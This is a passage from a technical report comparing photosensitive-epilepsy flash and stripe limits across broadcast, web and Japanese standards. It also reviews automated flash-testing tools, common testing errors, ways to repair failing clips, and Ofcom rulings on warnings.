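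The warning gives no numbers for luminance, area or rate, so a clip can't fail on it as it can for a fourth flash in a second. In practice, it is a reason to shorten or soften a long sequence that is close to the limits.

### Stripes

The 2023 recommendation includes the British numerical limits on stripes, which the first version left out. They appear only in an attachment marked as informative, as guidance that some administrations use.

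A pattern is potentially harmful if it has more than five pairs of light and dark stripes that differ in luminance by at least as much as the two states of a flash. Such a pattern may cover up to 40% of the screen if it is stationary, but only 25% if it changes direction, oscillates, flashes or reverses its contrast. The stripes can be curved or radial, and rows of polka dots can count as stripes. Patterns that flow smoothly in one direction are exempt.

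A window blind that fills 30% of the picture, with alternating slats of 37.5 and 73.1 cd/m², passes if the shot is still or the camera pans smoothly across it. It fails if the camera shakes so that the slats move back and forth.

The minimum of five pairs excludes very little. A 65-inch television is about 31 degrees wide at the reference distance for HDR viewing, 3.2 times the height of the screen. Six pairs across its full width make about 0.2 pairs per degree. Patients are most sensitive to about two to four pairs per degree, which is roughly 60 to 120 pairs across the screen. The result for the most dangerous patterns therefore depends on area, contrast and movement, and hardly at all on the number of stripes.

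### How the other standards differ

Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section 2* (2017) keeps the limits that the ITC set in 2001, and the web guidelines adapt them for computer screens. In Japan, the public broadcaster NHK and 民放連, the association of commercial broadcasters, wrote their own rules after the *Pokémon* episode. The Japan column below follows their *アニメーション等の映像手法について* (1998), as amended in 2006, and takes the HDR limits of the 2020 revision from Jordan and Vanderheiden.

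| | ITU | Ofcom | W3C (WCAG 2.3.1) | NHK and 民放連 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change that counts | 20 cd/m² or more, from below 160 | Same | 0.1 or more of maximum relative luminance, from below 0.8 | 10% or more |
| HDR, darker state at 160 cd/m² or above | Contrast over 1/17 | No rule | Contrast of 1/17 or more | Increase of an eighth or more |
| Flashes allowed in any second | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3, or 5 for up to 2 seconds if the change is 20% or less |
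| Spacing that is always acceptable | 334 or 360 ms | 9 frames | None | None |
| Area allowed | 25% of the screen | 25% of the screen | 25% of any 10-degree field of view | 25% of the screen |
| Abrupt scene changes | Count as flashes | Count as flashes | No separate rule | 3 a second, if the change is over 20% |
| Saturated red | Counts, no definition | Counts, no definition | Counts, with a definition | Needs particular care |
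| Stripes | Numerical limits, informative | Numerical limits | None | Should not fill most of the screen |

#### The same threshold in different units

Relative luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for the brightest white. W3C calculates it as 0.2126*R* + 0.7152*G* + 0.0722*B*, after converting the stored red, green and blue values into amounts of light. On a screen with a white of 200 cd/m², the web thresholds are the same as the broadcast ones:

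0.1 × 200 = 20 cd/m²

0.8 × 200 = 160 cd/m²

Although the thresholds match, the results sometimes differ because each organisation assumes a different curve between code values and light. In the ITU's table, a flash from black to code value 380 is a change of 17.3 cd/m², so it doesn't count. The same flash does count in the ITC's table, whose reference points Ofcom still uses, where the change is about 23.5 cd/m². It also counts under W3C's formula, which gives a relative luminance of 0.107, or 21.4 cd/m². The worked example is far enough from the threshold that every curve gives the same result.

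#### Nine frames

Ofcom sets its spacing exception at nine frames, which last 360 ms at 25 frames a second. At 60 frames a second they last only 150 ms, so the literal wording would permit more than six flashes a second at any brightness and size. Ofcom can't have intended this, so anyone applying the exception to faster video should use 360 ms instead of nine frames.

#### Where Japan is more lenient, and where it is stricter

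The three-frame version of the example fails the ITU limits at four flashes a second. Its change in signal is 140/876, or 16%, and Japan allows up to five flashes a second for changes of 10% to 20%. A two-second burst would therefore comply in Japan, but the full ten-second clip would not.

The Japanese guideline gives its thresholds for SDR as percentages without saying clearly what they are percentages of. According to an article that Jordan and Vanderheiden cite, checkers apply them to the video signal, before any conversion to light. This makes the rules stricter in dark pictures and more lenient in bright ones. A change from black to code value 160 is 11% of the signal, enough to count in Japan, but it raises the luminance to only 1 cd/m². A change from 840 to 920 is 9%, too small to count, yet the luminance goes from 149.5 to 189.2 cd/m², a rise almost twice what the ITU requires.

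Japan is clearly stricter on cuts and reversals of the whole picture. It allows three a second and counts each change separately, so the limit amounts to one and a half flashes. A full screen that flashes twice a second passes the ITU limits but fails the Japanese ones. Google's alphabet prompt, with about 2.7 cuts a second, would stay within both.

#### Small flashes on web pages

The largest difference is in area. W3C lets flashing cover up to about a quarter of any circle ten degrees across in the viewer's field of view. It states this limit as 0.006 steradians, a unit for how much of the view something takes up. The whole circle covers about 0.024 steradians.

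W3C converts this to pixels by using a block of 341 by 256 as an estimate of the ten-degree field. The block contains 87,296 pixels, and a quarter of it is 21,824. One passage in W3C's explanation gives 87,296 as the flashing area itself, which would make the limit four times as lenient, but the definition specifies a quarter, so 21,824 is the safer number. That is about 1% of the screen on a monitor of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. A blinking lamp that fills 5% of a full-screen video on that monitor passes every broadcast standard but fails the web one.

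These are CSS pixels, which web designers use to keep things about the same size on different devices. Jordan and Vanderheiden calculate that with CSS pixels of the intended size, the ten-degree field is closer to 416 by 416, and a quarter of that area is about 43,000 pixels. The older block is therefore about twice as strict as it needs to be.

W3C also requires checkers to test a video at the largest size people may watch it, and to test short clips on a loop if they may play that way. Looping can change the result for generated clips. A clip with two flashes in its first half-second and two in its last passes when it plays once, but it can fail on a loop because all four flashes then fall within a second.

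Fine, balanced patterns such as television static are exempt if the pieces are smaller than 0.1 degrees. A stricter criterion, 2.3.2, bans anything that flashes more than three times a second, whatever its size.

The U.S. Access Board's *9. Flashing*, a baseline for accessibility tests, uses the same definitions of luminance flashes and red flashes. W3C's *No flashing over threshold*, a draft for the next version of the guidelines, keeps the current thresholds but says the values will probably change as research on size and frequency continues.

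### Whether real screens match the assumptions

#### Brightness

The SDR limits all assume that the screen shows white at 200 cd/m². If the viewer turns up the brightness, every difference in luminance grows in proportion. A flash of 20 cd/m² becomes 50 cd/m² on a screen with white set to 500. On a phone with white set to 1,000, the two states in the worked example would be 187 and 366 cd/m², and a change that measures 4 cd/m² at the assumed white level would reach 20.

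Phones can get that bright. Jordan and Vanderheiden give a typical maximum of 600 to 1,000 cd/m² for popular high-end models, and 1,200 to 1,800 for HDR highlights. But people seldom seem to want that much brightness. In one study, 80% of phone use took place indoors or at night in dim light, and college-age participants generally preferred less than 200 cd/m² even in light as strong as outdoor shade on a sunny day. In a study of televisions at home, younger viewers, the group most at risk from flashing, preferred a peak of 160 cd/m² on average, and older viewers preferred 248.

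The two studies support 200 reasonably well as a general assumption, though both are more than ten years old and screens have become brighter since. The support is weaker for a phone in full sun. The viewer may turn up the brightness, which makes flashes larger, but reflections reduce the contrast and the viewer's pupils shrink. Nobody has worked out how these effects combine. If the exact screen is known, as with a public information kiosk, a checker can use its real luminance instead.

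Dim screens cause the opposite problem. *Luminance and thresholding limitations of virtual reality headsets for visual field testing* reports a highest measured luminance of 80 cd/m², on the HTC Vive, and lower luminance towards the edges of the view. If white is 80 cd/m², the states in the worked example are 15 and 29 cd/m². The difference of 14 cd/m² is below the flash threshold, so a checker who used the headset's real luminance would conclude that nothing flashes.

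That conclusion would be unsafe, because eyes that have adapted to the dark respond to smaller changes. Cinema has the same problem, with a standard white of only 48 cd/m². Scaling the threshold in proportion to white would give 4.8 cd/m² in a cinema and 8 cd/m² in the headset. Jordan and Vanderheiden warn that nobody knows how much protection this would provide, though it is more cautious than keeping the threshold at 20 cd/m². Relative luminance already scales this way, because a 10% threshold means 10% of each screen's own white.

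#### Size and distance

A quarter of the screen was a reasonable limit for a small television across the room, but on many current screens that area takes up much more of the viewer's field of view. Jordan and Vanderheiden used an earlier statistical model to estimate how many people with photosensitive epilepsy would respond if the middle 25% of various screens flashed at the most provocative rate and contrast.

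| Screen and viewing distance | Share of the screen that covers 0.006 steradians | Estimated share who would respond |
|---|---|---|
| 20-inch television, 7 times its height | 21.2% | 12% |
| 65-inch television, 3.2 times its height | 4.5% | 42% |
| Phone, 32 cm | 10.5% | 23% |
| Phone, 19 cm | 3.8% | 47% |
| Tablet with a child, 37 cm | 3.2% | 51% |
| 19-inch monitor, 68 cm | 2.6% | 57% |
| Virtual reality headset | 0.3% | 100% |

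The percentages are for the worst possible flashing, so they overstate the danger of most videos. They are more useful for comparing screens. A phone at a normal distance is less dangerous than its brightness suggests, because it takes up little of the view. Tablets and monitors are more dangerous than the large television.

W3C argues that CSS pixels make one limit suitable for every device, since a small screen held close and a large screen far away look about the same size. This works only if people keep to the expected distance. Moving a phone from 32 cm to 19 cm makes the same clip fill more than two and a half times as much of the viewer's field of view. W3C accepts that people who sit closer, or who zoom in, can be affected by flashing that is within the limit. The ITU advises viewers to sit at least two metres from the screen, but someone holding a phone can't do that.

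Even so, the web limit protects far more people at a desk than the broadcast limit does. Jordan and Vanderheiden estimate that, on the 19-inch monitor, the worst flashing puts at most about 16% of sensitive people at risk under the web limit, compared with 57% under the broadcast limit. When nobody knows where a clip will be shown, they recommend testing it at its largest size and allowing flashing to cover less than a quarter of any block of 416 by 416 CSS pixels.

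They recommend the web limit for headsets too, because a headset's display fills so much of the view that 25% of it covers far more than 0.006 steradians. One study found that headsets can provoke the same abnormal brain activity as the standard laboratory lamp, although the medical literature contains no reports of virtual reality causing seizures in this way.

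## Running an automated flash test

Checking one minute of suspect video by hand, frame by frame, can take 30 to 60 minutes, according to Jordan and Vanderheiden. Broadcasters therefore rely on flash tests, software that makes the same measurements and reports a pass or a fail. The standards leave some steps unspecified, so two tests can give different results for the same clip.

### From frames to a count

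A test that follows the limits closely works like this:

1. It decodes every frame into pixels, and often shrinks the picture to save time.
2. It converts each pixel's value into luminance, using the curve for the clip's format.
3. It compares each frame with the one before, pixel by pixel or in small blocks, to find where the picture became brighter or darker.
4. It adds up successive changes in the same direction, so a lamp that brightens over two frames produces one rise. When the direction reverses, it compares the total with the threshold of 20 cd/m².
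5. It pairs each rise with a fall to make a flash.
6. It adds up the area of everything that flashes at the same time, and ignores flashing that covers 25% of the screen or less.
7. It counts the flashes in the past second, and counts again after every new frame.
8. It repeats the process for changes to or from saturated red, and searches separately for stripes.

In the earlier example of a clip that switches brightness every three frames, step 3 finds no change in two of every three frames and a large change across half the screen in the third. Step 7 counts four flashes in a second, so the clip fails.

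Small programming choices can alter the result. Kothari and Srivastava (2021), in *Flikcer*, published the formulas and code for a test they wrote as students, and the code departs from the limits in several places:

- **Colour.** The formula averages red, green and blue equally, although green contributes most to luminance. Switching the screen between black and pure green is a change of about 143 cd/m² under W3C's formula. Flikcer's formula gives 19.9, just too little to count.
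- **Area.** According to the written description, a change counts as zero if it affects too little of the screen. The code omits this rule and averages the largest quarter of the changes, including any zeros. A lamp that fills 5% of the screen and changes by 150 cd/m² therefore gives an average of 30, and counts.
- **Rate.** The code looks for more than three changes in about a second, where the limits allow six. Two flashes a second are enough for a warning. It also restarts the count after each second or so, which can split a burst of flashing in two.

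### What the standards leave open

The ITU acknowledges that a unified way of measuring "needs further study". Each box in its example flowchart still requires a detailed definition. Besides the open questions about saturated red and the length of a change, a programmer has to make at least four decisions.

One choice is whether to compare single pixels or larger blocks. Jordan and Vanderheiden give the example of a fine checkerboard of two greys almost 40 cd/m² apart, which turns entirely into the lighter grey in the next frame. Pixel by pixel, half the screen has brightened by almost 40 cd/m². Averaged over larger blocks, the change is just under 20 cd/m², which is too small to count. From far enough away, viewers would see something closer to the average. Such patterns are rare, and video compression tends to remove them.

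Jordan and Vanderheiden suggest combining changes in different parts of the screen that occur within 20 ms of each other. At 120 frames a second, for example, 15% of the screen could brighten in one frame and another 15% in the next, 8 ms later. Neither area exceeds the limit alone, but viewers would probably see one flash covering 30%. Combining them makes no difference at 24 frames a second, where frames are 42 ms apart, but it does at 60.

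Motion is harder to handle. When a white van crosses a dark street, the pixels in its path become brighter and then darker, although nothing is flashing. Binnie and colleagues found that running feet, passing trains and fast camera movements could all produce misleading results. The ITU's flowchart and the Harding test, the best-known broadcast test, both compensate for motion before looking for flashes, by estimating how the picture has moved and allowing for that movement when comparing frames. No standard specifies when movement is fast enough to count as flicker. The trade site 4RFV describes a standard BBC test clip of a passenger in front of a train window with scenery rushing past. A flash test has to reject this clip, so train footage is sometimes a real hazard rather than a false alarm.

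The last decision is how to handle flashing that stays close to the limits for more than five seconds, for which the ITU gives no thresholds. The Harding test reports an extended failure if flashing was close to the limit in more than 80% of the frames in the past five seconds. Its maker hasn't published exactly what "close" means. Jordan and Vanderheiden advise programmers to make these thresholds adjustable.

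### The main tools

#### The Harding test

The Harding Flash and Pattern Analyser (HardingFPA) has been on sale since 2001. Customers can buy or rent a machine or pay for each video, and some other quality-control products contain the same analysis engine. According to HardingFPA's *Broadcast Industry*, the analyser tests video against the British, ITU and Japanese rules, among others. It also tests for stripes.

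Its maker, Cambridge Research Systems, spent four years on version 3.4 of the algorithms. The company's brochure, *Introducing the Harding Version 3.4 Analysis Algorithms*, describes them as robust to motion and image noise, and consistent across frame rates, resolutions and codecs (methods of compressing video). The brochure gives no error rates to support these claims.

#### PEAT

The Photosensitive Epilepsy Analysis Tool (PEAT) is a free Windows program from the Trace Center, the University of Maryland research centre where Jordan and Vanderheiden work. It uses an older version of the Harding engine, adapted to the web guidelines. The Trace Center's *Photosensitive Epilepsy Analysis Tool (PEAT) User Guide* lists tests for luminance flashes and red flashes but none for stripes. PEAT also warns of extended flashing if at least 80% of the images in five seconds contain at least a third of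 the flashing needed to fail the British rules.

PEAT is awkward to use with generated video. It accepts only AVI files under two gigabytes, recorded at 1,024 by 768 pixels and 25 or 30 frames a second, so a typical clip at 24 frames a second needs converting. It can also record a clip as it plays in a browser. Its licence prohibits using it on material produced commercially for television, film, home entertainment or games, according to the accessibility directory GPII. Someone could test a generated clip for their own website, but not a generated television advertisement.

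Version 1.6, from October 2016, is the newest listed in the Trace Center's *PEAT Release Notes*, and it still uses the old formula for red flashes. In December 2024, the Trace Center's *Publication of TRACE Research on Photosensitive Epilepsy Guidelines* announced that work was beginning on an open-source replacement.

#### IRIS

The games company Electronic Arts (2023) released IRIS, its own test for flashes and stripes, as open-source software. GamesIndustry.biz's *EA open sources photosensitivity analysis technology* reports that the company tried it on games including *Madden NFL 24*. Developers can run it early, while a flashing effect is still easy to change. Electronic Arts also describes a later plugin that analyses a game as it runs.

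*IRIS-Py*, a Python version of IRIS, can test a video file with one short command, so it would suit a program that requests clips from a generator. According to its description, the analysis is based on the web guidelines and ISO 9241-391. But Jordan and Vanderheiden found that IRIS doesn't strictly follow any international standard, so passing its test doesn't prove that a video complies with one.

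#### Apple's algorithm

Apple's *Video Flashing Reduction* (2023) describes an algorithm that detects flashing and then dims it on the viewer's own device. The detection half works very differently from the other tests. It calculates one average luminance for each frame, *l*, and a running average, *a*, which represents the brightness the viewer's eyes have adapted to. The contrast of the frame is then

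*c* = *l* / *a* − 1

A set of filters picks out changes in contrast at the rates people find most uncomfortable. The algorithm combines the results over a fraction of a second into an "energy", *e*, and converts this into a risk score from 0 to 100. With Apple's default settings, the score is zero up to an energy of 33, and above that it is

100 × (1 − exp(−((*e* − 33) / 200)³))

An energy of 100 gives a score of about 4, and an energy of 300 gives about 91. The score represents the risk of discomfort and has no pass mark. Apple chose the filters partly because they roughly matched the results of a study in which people rated how uncomfortable flickering light was.

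Apple's method can take account of the real screen. It uses the screen's maximum brightness, its size and the viewing distance.

However, averaging the whole frame can hide flashes. If the left half of the screen turns bright whenever the right half turns dark, the average doesn't change and the score stays at zero, although the whole screen is flashing. Alternating red and blue of equal luminance would also score zero. The algorithm is also designed to ignore isolated scene cuts, while the ITU counts each large change of brightness at a cut towards a flash. A video with a low score may therefore still fail the broadcast limits.

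| | HardingFPA | PEAT | IRIS | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | British, ITU, Japanese and others | Web guidelines | Draws on web guidelines and ISO 9241-391 | Own risk score |
| Red flashes | Yes | Yes, old formula | Yes | No |
| Stripes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Availability | Commercial | Free, with restrictions | Open source | Open source |

### How often tests disagree

No published study appears to have run these four tools on the same videos. The closest comparison is between PEAT and a learned detector, a program that learns from examples to recognise dangerous flashing.

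In *FlashGuard*, Pendyala (2025) made 1,000 ten-second videos of coloured backgrounds and shapes, some of which flashed, and used PEAT to label each one risky or safe. Pendyala then trained a simple statistical model on 800 of the videos to predict the label from a single number, the average change in colour from frame to frame. On 200 test videos, half of them risky according to PEAT, the model's label matched PEAT's for 160. It missed 14 of the 100 risky videos and wrongly flagged 26 of the 100 safe ones.

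This 20% disagreement is weak evidence of how often two established tests would differ. Pendyala's model was meant to copy PEAT, so every difference counted as the model's mistake, even if PEAT was wrong. The videos were also much simpler than real footage.

An average alone also doesn't show how close together the flashes are. A clip with four flashes in its first second and nine still seconds afterwards has the same average change as one with four identical flashes spread over ten seconds, so the model can't distinguish them. PEAT would fail the first clip if the flashes were large enough, and pass the second.

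False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use, because few videos are dangerous. If 1 clip in 100 were risky and the error rates stayed the same, only about 3% of the clips the model flagged would be risky.

Earlier attempts at learned detection don't provide a better comparison. Barbu, Banda and Katz trained a neural network on videos to which they had added flashing. They asked untrained observers to rate the results and didn't compare the network's output with the flash limits. Kothari and Srivastava also describe a neural network, but the code they printed uses fixed thresholds.

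Even the same test can give different results. Northeastern University's *Photosensitive Accessibility for Interactive Data Visualizations* reports a study of 1,132 interactive and animated charts in which risk scores varied significantly with the person using the chart. Games and interactive generated scenes have the same problem, but finished clips don't, because every viewer sees the same frames.

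### From upload to certificate in Britain

Because flash tests can disagree, British broadcasters decide in advance which ones they will accept. The Digital Production Partnership (DPP), which publishes their common technical requirements, keeps a list of products that the broadcasters consider competent to test video for photosensitive epilepsy risk.

A production company, or a specialist it hires, tests the finished programme. *PSE Testing and Certification*, a service page from a British post-production company, describes a Harding test that analyses the video in real time, so an hour-long programme takes an hour. If the programme fails, an editor changes the sequence that failed and tests it again. The post-production company offers one free retest. After a pass, the certificate goes to the broadcaster with the video. When the DPP introduced wider quality-control reports for digital files,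 it modelled their delivery on this practice.

Netflix asks for the test result whether the programme passes or fails, so it has a record of failures. A company that only collects results still has to decide what to do about failures.

Television advertisements go through Clearcast, which checks them before broadcast. Clearcast's *Flash Checklist (PSE)* describes an automatic test of every advertisement that an agency uploads. The procedure depends on how finished the advertisement is:

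- **Rough cut.** A failure doesn't stop the review. Clearcast's staff still give full feedback, and the agency can use an online test to find the frames responsible, change the edit and submit it again.
- **Final version.** The advertisement must pass a program called Vidchecker, which also checks other technical requirements. If it fails, the agency can use Vidchecker's report to find the worst frames, and then upload a corrected version to the same submission. A pass produces a certificate.

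Clearcast accepts certificates from other approved products at the rough-cut stage, but not for the final version. An advertisement that has passed the Harding test could therefore still fail at Clearcast, and the agency couldn't use the Harding certificate to overturn the result. This rule prevents advertisers from trying several tests until they pass one, and ensures that Clearcast tests the file it received.

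The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) is more flexible, telling advertisers to use the Harding test or a "suitably robust equivalent". If a complaint looks serious, the ASA asks Ofcom's technical specialists for advice. In 2012, it upheld complaints about a Citroën advertisement in which the word "YES" flashed repeatedly on an orange background. Ofcom found that parts of the advertisement exceeded three technical limits.

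Dangerous material still gets through occasionally. Jordan and Vanderheiden reviewed Ofcom's published decisions from 2005 to 2021 and found 30 broadcasts that exceeded the limits, fewer than two a year across many channels. Viewers made 80% of the initial complaints, so the count probably misses broadcasts that nobody complained about. Live programmes are a particular weakness. For example, in September 2015, Ofcom found that the live final of *The Voice UK* had broken its rules.

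### How a test goes wrong

Many errors come from the settings or the file rather than the detection algorithm. Running a few clips with known results through the same process, as broadcasters do with the BBC's train clip, can catch these errors. A white frame should measure 200 cd/m² in SDR, and a full screen that switches between black and white every three frames at 24 frames a second should fail. The ITU expects dangerous flashing to be obvious to viewers, so if nobody can see why a clip failed, the settings should be checked. The person checking should step through the frames one at a time instead of playing the clip, because many people with photosensitive epilepsy don't know they have it.

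#### Testing the wrong version

Adding captions to a clip, enlarging it or compressing it again after a flash test can change the result. Near the middle of the brightness range, one step in an 8-bit file is about 1 cd/m², so compression that shifts a pixel by a single step can push a change of 19.5 cd/m² over the 20 cd/m² threshold. Larger edits can add new flashing.

A mismatch in length, resolution or file size between the report and the published file is a sign that a different file was tested. To be certain, the tester can record a digital fingerprint of the tested file, a short code that changes if any of the data changes, and compare it with the published file's. It is safest to test the exact file that viewers will receive, but if a platform compresses uploads again, only the platform can do this.

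#### Wrong brightness or colour settings

Some 8-bit files store black as 16 and white as 235, while others use the full range from 0 to 255. If a clip of the first kind flickers between code values 110 and 136, the real change is 20.9 cd/m², but a test that processes it as full-range measures only 17.7 cd/m² and misses the flash. Processing a full-range clip as 16 to 235 can fail a clip that should pass.

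HDR causes larger errors. Jordan and Vanderheiden (2022) point out in *Proposal*, a draft of clearer notes for the web guidelines, that relative luminance depends on the format's maximum luminance. A threshold of 10% is 20 cd/m² in SDR, but 100 in HLG and 1,000 in PQ. A test that applied the web formula directly to PQ video would miss almost every flash. Such an error shows up when a white frame gives the wrong luminance, or when a clip that obviously flashes gets a perfect result.

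#### A changed frame rate

A clip at 24 frames a second has to be converted before PEAT can test it. Repeating every fourth frame gives 30 frames a second and preserves the timing. If software instead plays the original frames at 30 a second, the clip runs 25% faster, and three flashes a second become 3.75, which can cause a false failure. This error can be detected from the clip's length, because a ten-second clip will last only eight seconds.

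Dropping frames is more dangerous because it can hide flashes from the test. A clip that switches between black and white on every frame has 12 flashes a second. If a preview keeps only every second frame, the remaining frames are all black or all white, and the test finds no flashes. The frame count in the report should therefore match the original file's, apart from any frames that a converter deliberately repeated.

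#### Cropping and enlarging

A phone version of a widescreen clip may keep only a tall strip from the middle, about 32% of the original picture. If a flashing sign fills 10% of the original and lies entirely inside the strip, it fills about 32% of the crop. The crop therefore exceeds the broadcast area limit, even though the original passes. Adding black bars instead makes the flashing a smaller share of the frame.

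Under the web guidelines, a clip that passes at one size can fail when enlarged. The Trace Center (2022) used PEAT to test an animation of a spinning beacon light, which passed at its original size but failed the limits for both luminance and red flashes at three times that size. PEAT's guide suggests testing a video at the size it will have on the web page. W3C's rule of testing at the largest size is better for most online video, since a clip that passes at a larger size will also pass at a smaller one.

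#### Missing tests and missing pictures

A pass covers only the hazards the test checks for. PEAT can pass a clip full of dangerous stripes because it doesn't test for them. The report should therefore list the overall result, each check that ran, and the standard behind each check.

A test can also pass a clip that the software failed to record. PEAT's recording feature can't capture some video players and shows a black rectangle in their place, which will pass because it doesn't flash. The tester can catch this by opening the recording to check that it contains the clip.

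## Deciding what to do with a video that fails

A publisher whose clip exceeds the flash limits can repair it, withhold it, show it with a warning, or rely on the viewer's device to filter out the flashing. These options differ most in how well they protect people who don't know they are photosensitive.

| Choice | Protects people who don't know they are photosensitive | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
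| Repair | Yes | Editing time, and a changed picture |
| Withhold | Yes | Nobody sees the video, even if the failure was a false alarm |
| Filter on the device | Only if the filter is already on | Blur or dimming |
| Warn | Hardly | The flashing is still there |

### Repairing the sequence

Ordinary flashing breaks the limits only if it is too strong, too fast and too large at once, so an editor can make the clip pass by correcting any one of the three. In the earlier example, half the screen switches between code values 500 and 640 every three frames. The clip fails because this produces four flashes a second over that area, each changing the luminance by 35.6 cd/m².

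The editor could remove every second flash by keeping the picture dark where the flash would have been. This leaves two flashes a second and doesn't change the clip's length. If people are moving in the shot, the editor has to darken the bright frames rather than replace them with copies of dark ones. W3C's *Three Flashes or Below Threshold* gives a similar example, a film scene edited so that lightning flashes only three times in any second.

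Lowering the contrast also works. If the bright state drops from code value 640 to 560, its luminance falls to 51.1 cd/m² and each change is 13.6 cd/m², which is too small to count. Raising the dark state instead can produce a misleading pass, because in SDR no change counts once the darker state reaches 160 cd/m².

The editor could reduce the flashing area by shrinking the whole picture and putting a black border around it. If the picture is shrunk to 70% of its original width and height, the flashing covers 24.5% of the frame. That would pass if the whole frame were shown, but a television that cuts off 3.5% of the width and height would raise the share to 26.3%. At 65%, the flashing covers about 21% of the frame and 23% of what the viewer sees on that television, though on a full-screen monitor it would still be far over the web limit.

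Slowing the flashes is usually the best of these repairs, because the limit on rate appears to protect the most people and the flash rate is the same on every screen. Reducing the contrast is less reliable, because a change of 13.6 cd/m² becomes 34 cd/m² on a phone with white set to 500 cd/m². An editor with time can do both. Neither repair shortens the flashing, and the ITU cautions about sequences longer than five seconds, which is a reason to hold the light steady for part of the clip.

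Saturated red needs a separate repair, because a change to or from it counts towards a flash whatever the luminance. Suppose the screen alternates between pure red and a grey, both at 42.5 cd/m². Under W3C's definition, a colour is saturated red if red makes up at least 80% of its light. Adding green and blue, each at 15% of the amount of red, lowers red's share to 77%. But the extra light raises the luminance to 66.1 cd/m², which is 23.6 cd/m² above the grey, enough to count as an ordinary flash. The editor therefore also has to dim the new colour, by at least 6% to avoid the flash or by about a third to match the grey. Slowing the changes to three a second or fewer would make both adjustments unnecessary.

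The user can also regenerate a generated clip with a different prompt, for example one that asks for steady light. The result is a new video and needs its own complete test.

### Withholding the video

Withholding the clip is the safest choice if nobody can repair it in time. Clearcast withholds advertisements until they pass, which delays the advertiser.

Withholding a generated clip usually does little harm, because the user can make another one. It does more harm when the footage can't be replaced, such as a recording of a news event. The main argument against withholding generated clips automatically is that false alarms could outnumber real hazards if dangerous clips are rare. Letting the user repair the clip or ask for a second check would reduce the harm from false alarms without showing the clip in the meantime.

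### Filtering on the viewer's device

The ITU recommends filters for a very small number of highly susceptible viewers. Making every broadcast safe for them would unacceptably limit the pictures that everyone else sees. A filter in the receiver also works on video from any source, including untested material.

One type is the adaptive temporal filter, which reduces rapid changes from frame to frame. The ITU leaves the design to manufacturers but expects a typical reduction of 20 decibels (dB) or more at 10 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) and above. A 20 dB reduction makes a change ten times smaller. If the filter works on luminance, a swing of 150 cd/m² at 12 flashes a second would shrink to about 15 cd/m², and a swing from black to white would shrink to about 20 cd/m², right at the threshold.

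The filter can't perfectly separate flicker from movement, so stronger filtering blurs the video more. It may also do little for slower flashing, such as the clip in the repair example, which flashes four times a second. That rate exceeds the limits but is well below 10 Hz.

The ITU also describes an optical filter for extremely photosensitive viewers, with one layer that reflects deep red light and another that absorbs all visible colours evenly. The second layer darkens the whole picture, whether or not anything is flashing.

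Apple's software dims the picture only when its detector finds a risk. For each point in the picture, it calculates a new luminance:

*l*out = *f*L × [*a* × (1 − *f*C) + *l*in × *f*C]

Here *l*in is the original luminance and *a* is the detector's running average. The contrast factor, *f*C, pulls every point towards that average, and the luminance factor, *f*L, darkens the result. Both factors are 1 when there is no risk, which leaves the picture unchanged.

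The factors depend on the risk score. With Apple's default settings, a score of 10 out of 100 gives a contrast factor of 0.5 and a luminance factor of 0.75. Their product is 0.375, so a flash between 100 and 500 cd/m² is reduced from a change of 400 cd/m² to 150 cd/m². At a score of 100, the contrast factor is zero, and the formula replaces the picture with an even grey at half the average brightness. After the flashing stops, the effect fades with a time constant of two seconds, so more than a third of it remains two seconds later.

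This is a reasonable tradeoff for someone who would otherwise risk a seizure, but few other viewers would want it on all the time, and Apple applies it only for users who opt in. The software works in real time and can't check upcoming frames, so the first few flashes may get through. A platform could avoid that delay by analysing the file beforehand, since Apple's detector can annotate stored video. But the filter would still miss the red and alternating flashes that the detector can't identify.

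### When Ofcom accepts a warning

Under rule 2.12, an adequate warning can replace compliance with the flash limits only if following the guidance is not reasonably practicable and the flashing is editorially justified. Recorded material seldom qualifies, as Ofcom's decisions show.

#### The Olympics film

On 4 June 2007, BBC One's evening news showed part of the animated logo for the 2012 London Olympics. Ofcom (2007) tested the extract and found too many flashes in a 45-frame diving sequence, which lasted about two seconds. It had received eight complaints, including one from the British Epilepsy Association. TV Technology's *London Olympics Logo Triggers Seizure Concern* cites news reports that up to 25 people had suffered seizures, vomiting or migraines.

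The BBC argued that the launch was a significant news event and that it had no chance to preview the film or time to assess it. It had expected a major public body to test its own graphics, and said it would not normally test such images itself. Ofcom replied that broadcasters are responsible for what they transmit, whatever the source, and found a breach of what was then Rule 2.13. A platform could make a similar argument about a clip from a well-known generator, but on Ofcom's reasoning that argument would fail for a broadcaster.

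#### The Prodigy concert

Sky had a stronger editorial case in November 2012, when Sky Arts 1 showed highlights of the Download rock festival. During a song by The Prodigy, strobe lights broke the limits for a total of about 1 minute 45 seconds, nearly half the performance. Sky had warned viewers at the start of the programme to expect flashing images throughout, but did not repeat the warning before the song, which opened the second part.

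Sky argued that strobes are inherent to such concerts, that its audience would expect them, and that heavy editing would stop viewers from seeing the performance as the artists intended. It also relied on a passage in Ofcom's guidance about flashing in scenes from real life. Ofcom (2013) explained that the passage only describes such flashing as rare and does not excuse it. The programme was recorded and edited, so following the guidance was practicable. Ofcom also found the editorial justification insufficient and the single warning clearly inadequate.

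Sky had offered to repeat the warning before the song in any future broadcast, but that would have dealt with only one of Ofcom's three objections. Ofcom said that recorded material might be acceptable if the flashing is "demonstrably integral to the sequence", which might cover a film of an artwork made from flashing lights. But it added that some flashing is so intense and prolonged that even a broadcaster with a good editorial reason for showing it would find it very difficult to comply.

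#### The *Voice UK* final

The exception is easier to justify for live programmes, but the April 2015 final of the BBC singing competition *The Voice UK* did not qualify. Lighting columns on stage pulsed about 12 times in just over 1.5 seconds, and later about 20 times in just over 3.5 seconds. The second burst was brighter and covered more of the screen. One viewer complained that there had been no warning.

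The BBC admitted that the production team had made a series of mistakes. The lighting had failed a flash test at the dress rehearsal. The lighting director changed it, and the team wrongly believed that this had solved the problem. Nobody told the commissioning editor about the failure, although the BBC's procedures required it. Ofcom (2015) decided that compliance was practicable because the failed test had given the BBC a chance to fix the lighting. It found a breach without considering editorial justification or the lack of a warning.

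In the Prodigy case, Ofcom had considered justification even after finding that compliance was practicable. The 2015 approach fits the wording of the rule better, because the broadcaster has to meet both conditions. Like recorded television, a finished generated clip can be changed before publication, so it would seldom meet the first condition if the rule applied to it.

#### The Citroën advertisement

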